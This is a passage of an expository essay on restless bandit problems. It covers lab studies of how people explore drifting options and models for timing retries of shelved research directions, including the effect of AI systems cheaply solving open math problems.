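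Knox and colleagues' study distinguishes two ways of updating beliefs, as Yu (2012) explains in *Planning for uncertainty*. A reflexive chooser changes their mind only after observing a change, while a reflective one also allows for changes they couldn't see, for example by letting their belief about the hidden arm drift back towards 0.5. Knox and colleagues concluded that people are reflective. *Risk, Unexpected Uncertainty, and Estimation Uncertainty* (Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts, 2011) likewise cites evidence that people facing six restless arms update their beliefs in a Bayesian way rather than by simple reinforcement. But Knox and colleagues also found that their participants were myopic, choosing whichever option they believed would pay most on that trial without considering how the information might help them later.

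The difference can be large. *Exploratory Decision-Making as a Function of Lifelong Experience, Not Cognitive Decline*, a later study, uses the same task with 200 choices per participant and a 7.5% chance of a jump on each trial. Suppose someone has been choosing the higher option for *n* trials and its value hasn't moved. Either nothing has jumped, which has probability 0.925^*n*, or the other option has jumped once, which has probability *n* × 0.075 × 0.925^(*n* − 1). The second possibility becomes more likely than the first at *n* = 13, so a myopic chooser doesn't check the other option until then. Someone who wants the highest total over a long game should check after about five trials, even though they will probably give up 10 points by checking.

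Myopia can't fully explain why Biele's participants avoided the hot stove effect. In the leapfrog task, the neglected option eventually has the higher expected payoff, so even a myopic chooser returns to it. With the hidden arm and a safe payoff of 0.5, a myopic chooser never returns after a loss, even with accurate beliefs. People who do return in such a problem must have another reason, such as relying on small samples, random variation in their choices or wanting to check the option's current payoff.

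Chernulich and colleagues found signs of such a wish. Their 83 participants could stay in a market or leave it for a constant 92 points per half-second. The market payoff fluctuated around 100, on average closing 15% of its distance from that level every half-second. Participants knew how the process worked, and they played 20 paid rounds of 80 seconds. One group could always see the market payoff, while the other saw it only while they were in the market. In simulations, a rational forecaster stayed out 33% of the time when leaving hid the payoff and 31% when it didn't. Participants instead stayed out less, and for shorter spells, when leaving hid the payoff.

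Chernulich and colleagues conclude that people value information and explore to get it, which is hard to reconcile with the myopic choices in the leapfrog task. But people may return to the market too early simply because they can't see it and assume the payoff is back near 100. If the payoff is 84 when someone leaves, the best forecast takes five half-seconds to climb back above 92. Under either explanation, partial feedback increased risk-taking rather than reducing it. The market's high average payoff probably contributed, because it meant that returning would soon be worthwhile even for someone who didn't care about information.

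### When a bad option slowly improves

Konstantinidis and colleagues also changed the odds in their experiment, which had 525 participants in all. In the rising condition, the chance that the risky option would pay 500 points started at 1% and rose by one percentage point per trial. In the falling condition, it started at 100% and fell at the same rate. Over the 100 trials, the risky option was worth the same on average as the safe option's 250 points in both conditions, and someone who always knew the current odds would have chosen it about half the time. Participants chose it 55% of the time when its odds were falling but only 35% of the time when they were rising. In the falling condition, they soon chose it about as often as it paid, whereas in the rising condition many stayed with the safe option well after the risky one had become better.

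The hot stove effect could explain this under partial feedback, because people who tried the risky option early in the rising condition almost always got nothing and had reason to stop trying it. But Konstantinidis and colleagues found the same difference under full feedback, when everyone could see the improvement. Relying on old results can cause the delay by itself. Someone who weighted all past results equally would rate the rising option below the safe one until about the last trial, and the falling option above the safe one throughout. Someone who went only by the latest result would choose the risky option about half the time in either condition. People's actual choices fell between these extremes.

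The researchers fitted three learning models to each participant's choices to see how much memory mattered. In all three, people who relied more on recent results adapted better, whichever way the odds were moving. Konstantinidis and colleagues also describe earlier work by Lejarraga and others, in which groups outperformed the average individual while conditions were stable but adapted less well after a sudden change. Lejarraga and others suggested that the groups' better memory had made it harder for them to adapt.

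Recency is therefore useful when payoffs drift, even though it also makes people quick to leave an option after a loss. Under partial feedback, however, it can help people notice that an option has improved only if they still try it occasionally. A participant who gave up on the rising option after a few early zeros saw no newer results from it, so even their latest evidence about it was out of date.

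## What the models imply for choosing research directions

Some of the earliest work on bandit problems was about planning research. In 1933 William Thompson asked how to divide patients between two treatments while evidence about both was still coming in, so that fewer patients would get the worse one. Niño-Mora calls this a research-planning problem. John Gittins wrote his 1968 doctoral thesis on allocating resources in chemical research, six years before he and Jones presented the Gittins index. But research directions often change while nobody in the group is working on them, whereas Thompson's treatments had fixed success rates and the Gittins index is optimal only if arms don't change while they aren't being used.

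### Research directions as arms

In this use of the model, an arm is a research direction, such as a proof technique or a family of drug compounds. Playing an arm means spending a period, perhaps a month, on that direction, and resting it means working on something else. The arm's state is how workable the direction is with current tools, data and background results, and its payoff is the value of what the month's work produces. The safe option is work with dependable results, such as applying an established method to one more case.

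The value of a research direction can change while it is set aside, because of events elsewhere. A new instrument, a larger data set or a theorem from another field can make a failed approach workable, while a rival's publication can make a promising one worthless. Both kinds of change have recently happened very quickly in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. This gave researchers good reason to revisit similar problems they had shelved, but anyone saving one of the solved problems for later lost the chance to solve it first.

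### When to retry a failed direction

With an arm that stays in the same state 90% of the time and a safe payoff of 0.5, the best policy returned to the arm in the fifth period after a bad result. Other numbers lead to very different advice. If the arm switches state with probability *q* each period, good spells last 1/*q* periods on average, and the belief in the *k*-th period after a bad result is

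*b*(*k*) = ½[1 − (1 − 2*q*)^*k*].

The earlier formula for the average payoff of a chooser who returns in that period becomes

[(*k* − 1)*s* + *b*(*k*)/*q*] / [*k* + *b*(*k*)/*q*].

The table gives the best *k* for two speeds of change and two safe payoffs. The last column is the average for someone who always knows the arm's state.

| Average spell | Safe payoff | Best period of return | Chance that the retry succeeds | Average payoff | Average with full knowledge |
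|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 periods | 0.5 | 5th | 34% | 0.641 | 0.75 |
| 100 periods | 0.5 | 14th | 12% | 0.715 | 0.75 |
| 10 periods | 0.8 | 15th | 48% | 0.808 | 0.90 |
| 100 periods | 0.8 | 30th | 23% | 0.871 | 0.90 |

When spells last 100 periods and the safe payoff is 0.5, the retry fails about seven times in eight. It is still worth making, because a failure loses only one period, while a success is followed by a hundred good ones on average. Returning anywhere from the 8th period to the 30th gives an average payoff above 0.7, so a rough idea of how fast the field changes is enough to time the retry.

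When spells are short and the safe payoff is 0.8, even the best-timed retries add only 0.008 per period to the safe payoff, and returning before the eighth period is worse than never returning. A researcher with good, dependable work in a fast-changing field can reasonably forget about a failed direction. But having dependable work isn't enough reason by itself, because an occasional retry adds 0.071 when good spells last 100 periods, as in the last row.

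If the arm has no persistence, its chance of success is 0.5 in every period, regardless of past results or how long the chooser has been away. The chooser should therefore always take the safe payoff if it is above 0.5 and always choose the arm if it is below.

Each of these retries takes a whole period. Suppose that in the third case a researcher can learn the direction's state at the start of a period by giving up 0.08, a tenth of the safe payoff, perhaps by running a small pilot or asking someone who has the new instrument. If the state is bad, the researcher carries on with the safe work in the same period. The best plan is now to check every four periods, which adds 0.039 per period instead of 0.008. When a check takes little effort, it can therefore be worthwhile even for a direction that doesn't justify a full retry.

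Such checks have become very cheap in some fields. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that an OpenAI model fully or partly solved hundreds of the 4,000 open problems it was given, at very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing per result. Most attempts failed, but at such prices a mathematician can afford to retry a shelved problem whenever the tools improve.

The order of work within a direction also matters. Steinhardt (2018), in *Research as a stochastic decision process*, recommends starting with the tasks that yield the most information per unit of time, rather than the easiest ones. Suppose a project succeeds only if two steps both work. One takes four weeks and succeeds 90% of the time, while the other takes two weeks and succeeds half the time. The project takes an average of 4 weeks to succeed or fail if the riskier step comes first, and 5.8 weeks if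 the safer one does. This assumes that the odds are fixed and that a step that works once will keep working. If conditions drift, an early result may be out of date by the time the rest of the project depends on it.

### Learning from other people's attempts

The easiest way to check a direction is to read about someone else's attempt, but if everyone can do that, nobody has much reason to go first. Suppose the third case has two groups that share every result and can both work on a good direction without interfering with each other. One group makes all the retries. The other joins it in the period after a success, and both leave after the next bad result. The first group does best by retrying in the 15th period. It then gains 0.008 per period over safe work, while the other gains 0.024. Their combined gain would be largest with a retry in the ninth period, but the first group's gain would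 then fall to 0.005.

Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, found behaviour consistent with this kind of free-riding when participants could learn from one another's choices. They also found "lonely pioneers", who experimented while others did not. In the simulations of Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, scientists left to themselves are inefficient, and encouraging unpopular, risky science sometimes improves the outcome. Both studies assume that an option's underlying quality is fixed. Drift should make the problem worse, because a pioneer's results can go out of date and somebody has to keep retesting the option.

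In *Preferential Attachment and the Search for Successful Theories*, Alexander (2013) drops part of that assumption by letting the set of available theories change over time. Learners who choose theories in proportion to their accumulated success cannot keep up in a reasonable time. They succeed if they discount old results and learn socially, with popular choices attracting more followers. Popularity can therefore help people find new theories, whereas in Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulations unpopular work may need support.

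It is doubtful how much of this applies to real science. In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) changed several assumptions in an earlier bandit model by Kevin Zollman, including how scientists assess rival theories. They found that the effect of closer contact between scientists depends heavily on context. They also argue, in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* (2018), that results from such models don't justify conclusions about actual research. The free-riding argument is more secure than most, because it assumes only that results are shared and that attempts take resources, and because it has some laboratory support.

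Researchers have another reason not to share their work when only the first solution counts. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour of work on a problem can now trigger a huge AI-powered effort to solve it. Researchers may then keep promising directions to themselves, so everyone else needs more effort to check which directions are worth pursuing.

### What laboratories do

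*Navigating the Exploitation-Exploration Tradeoff* (Zhuo 2025) uses data on nearly a million experimental trials that American structural biology laboratories ran between 2000 and 2015 to determine the shapes of more than 300,000 proteins. Zhuo treats each protein as an arm and each trial as a play, and only the first success on a protein yields a reward. The problem is restless because scientific advances elsewhere can change the odds of success for a protein that a laboratory has put aside.

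Zhuo compared ten decision rules with the choices of the four largest laboratories from 2005 onwards. The best-fitting rule takes a project's expected payoff, adds a bonus that shrinks with each trial, and subtracts a penalty that grows with the time since the last trial. In other words, the laboratories were keen to try new projects but seldom went back to old ones. By contrast, the Whittle index of the hidden arm rises with time after a failure.

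This doesn't prove that the laboratories neglected good projects. Staff may have moved on, or known something about the old proteins that isn't in the data. Zhuo's simulations of other rules are suggestive but don't isolate the effect of the penalty. A greedy rule, which always picks the project with the highest expected payoff, was never the best for any laboratory, and at one in Illinois it earned less than a third of what the laboratory's own rule did. But at one in California, the greedy rule earned 25% more than the laboratory's own, and a rule that tries every project once before switching to the greedy rule earned 28% more. Both rules drop the bonus for new projects as well as the penalty on old ones, so either change could explain the improvement.

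### Where research departs from the model

Every play of the hidden arm gives a clear answer, but research seldom does. In Zhuo's data, 98% of trials failed. Suppose a good direction yields a result in only 5% of periods and a bad one never does. One failure then lowers the belief that a direction is good from 0.5 to only 0.487, and if the direction never changes, it takes 43 failures in a row to lower the belief to 0.1. If the direction switches state with probability 0.1 each period, the belief never falls below about 0.45, because the state changes faster than the evidence accumulates. With a switching probability of 0.01, the lower limit is about 0.16.

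A rule such as "return in the 14th period after a bad result" is of little use when success is rare even in good times. Researchers then need signs of progress that come before the final result, but some fields have no reliable ones. Zhuo notes that a trial can fail at the last step and the next trial on the same protein can fail at the first. When the rare successes are also very valuable, a few early failures are even weaker evidence about whether the direction is worth pursuing.

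Results can also arrive late. If a success is reported ten periods after it happens, the probability that the direction is still good is 0.91 when spells last 100 periods, but only 0.55 when they last ten. In a fast-changing field, a crude test that gives an immediate result can be more useful than a careful one that takes a year.

Whittle's method evaluates each arm separately, but research directions often resemble one another. The protein laboratories predicted a protein's chances from earlier trials on similar ones. A trial on one project therefore has some value for every related project, which the first project's index leaves out. If a similar approach starts to work, that is also a reason to retry a resting direction sooner than the time since its last trial alone would justify.

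Working on a direction can also change its value. *Rotting Bandits Are No Harder Than Stochastic Ones* deals with arms that lose value whenever someone plays them, as a topic does when the easy results run out. In the passage Willison quotes, Tao says that people are now using up good open problems in "a non-renewable fashion". If rest doesn't restore a direction, a researcher should go back to it only when the alternatives have become worse than it. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* gives one learning rule for arms that decline with use and arms that decline whether or not anyone plays them. It doesn't cover directions that improve while nobody is working on them, which is the case that matters most when deciding whether to retry one.

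Practice can have the opposite effect, since experience with a protein may raise the odds that later trials succeed. A single period is then too short for a fair test, because the first few periods go into regaining lost skill. Suppose we add this to the earlier calculation as a penalty of 1 for each return, equal to two periods at the safe payoff of 0.5. When spells last ten periods, the penalty moves the best time to return from the 5th period to the 10th and lowers the average payoff from 0.641 to 0.551. When spells last 100 periods, it moves the best time from the 14th period to the 26th but lowers the average payoff only from 0.715 to 0.688. Switching penalties are therefore a much stronger reason to stay put in a fast-changing field than in a slow one.

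Some directions lapse if nobody uses them, for example when a licence expires or the last person who can run the equipment leaves. If the slower arm disappears unless someone plays it by the tenth period, the chooser can return in the tenth period instead of the 14th and still average 0.713, so keeping the arm available barely lowers the average. But when spells last ten periods and the safe payoff is 0.8, returning every fifth period to keep the arm available would average only 0.785, so it is better to let the arm lapse.

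### When nobody knows how fast things change

The calculations so far assume that the researcher knows the odds of a change. Slivkins and Upfal, in *Adapting to a Changing Environment*, consider arms whose expected payoffs each take a small random step every period, with a typical size of σ, the volatility. Because the steps partly cancel out, an arm that has rested for *t* periods has typically moved by about σ√*t*. In the version where playing an arm reveals its expected payoff, the chooser plays the current leader at least every other period. In the remaining periods, the chooser retries any arm for which σ√*t*, multiplied by a safety factor, is at least as large as its gap to the leader.

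If the gap was 0.2 at the last look, σ is 0.02 and the safety factor is 2, the arm is due for a retry when 2 × 0.02 × √*t* reaches 0.2, which takes 25 periods. With a gap of 0.4, it takes 100. Doubling the gap makes the wait four times as long, as does halving the volatility. A research direction that lost narrowly therefore deserves a much earlier retry than one that failed badly.

Slivkins and Upfal compare this rule with a simpler plan: test every arm, play the best for a fixed stretch, then start again. Apart from logarithmic factors, the average loss relative to always choosing the best arm is proportional to σ² under their rule but to σ under the simpler plan. When σ is small, this favours retrying each direction when it comes due over reviewing them all periodically. The advantage is less certain in research, because it depends on seeing an arm's expected payoff exactly. When the chooser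 sees only noisy payoffs, their guarantee for a different rule is again proportional to σ, and they leave open whether a better rule exists.

Other methods assume less about how payoffs move. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards* (2014) assumes only a limit on the total change. Some algorithms discard old payoffs once they detect a shift, and *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* describes several that also keep testing arms that look poor, in case they have improved. A researcher also needs to retest directions that look poor, because discounting old failures doesn't show whether a direction has improved.

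In Slivkins and Upfal's model, the chooser can also learn each arm's volatility by playing it for a short block of periods and repeating this at long intervals. This works because the problem continues forever. A researcher who reconsiders direction every two years makes about twenty choices in a forty-year career, which is too few to measure how fast each direction changes. The history of the field is a better guide, especially how long approaches that failed at first took to work.
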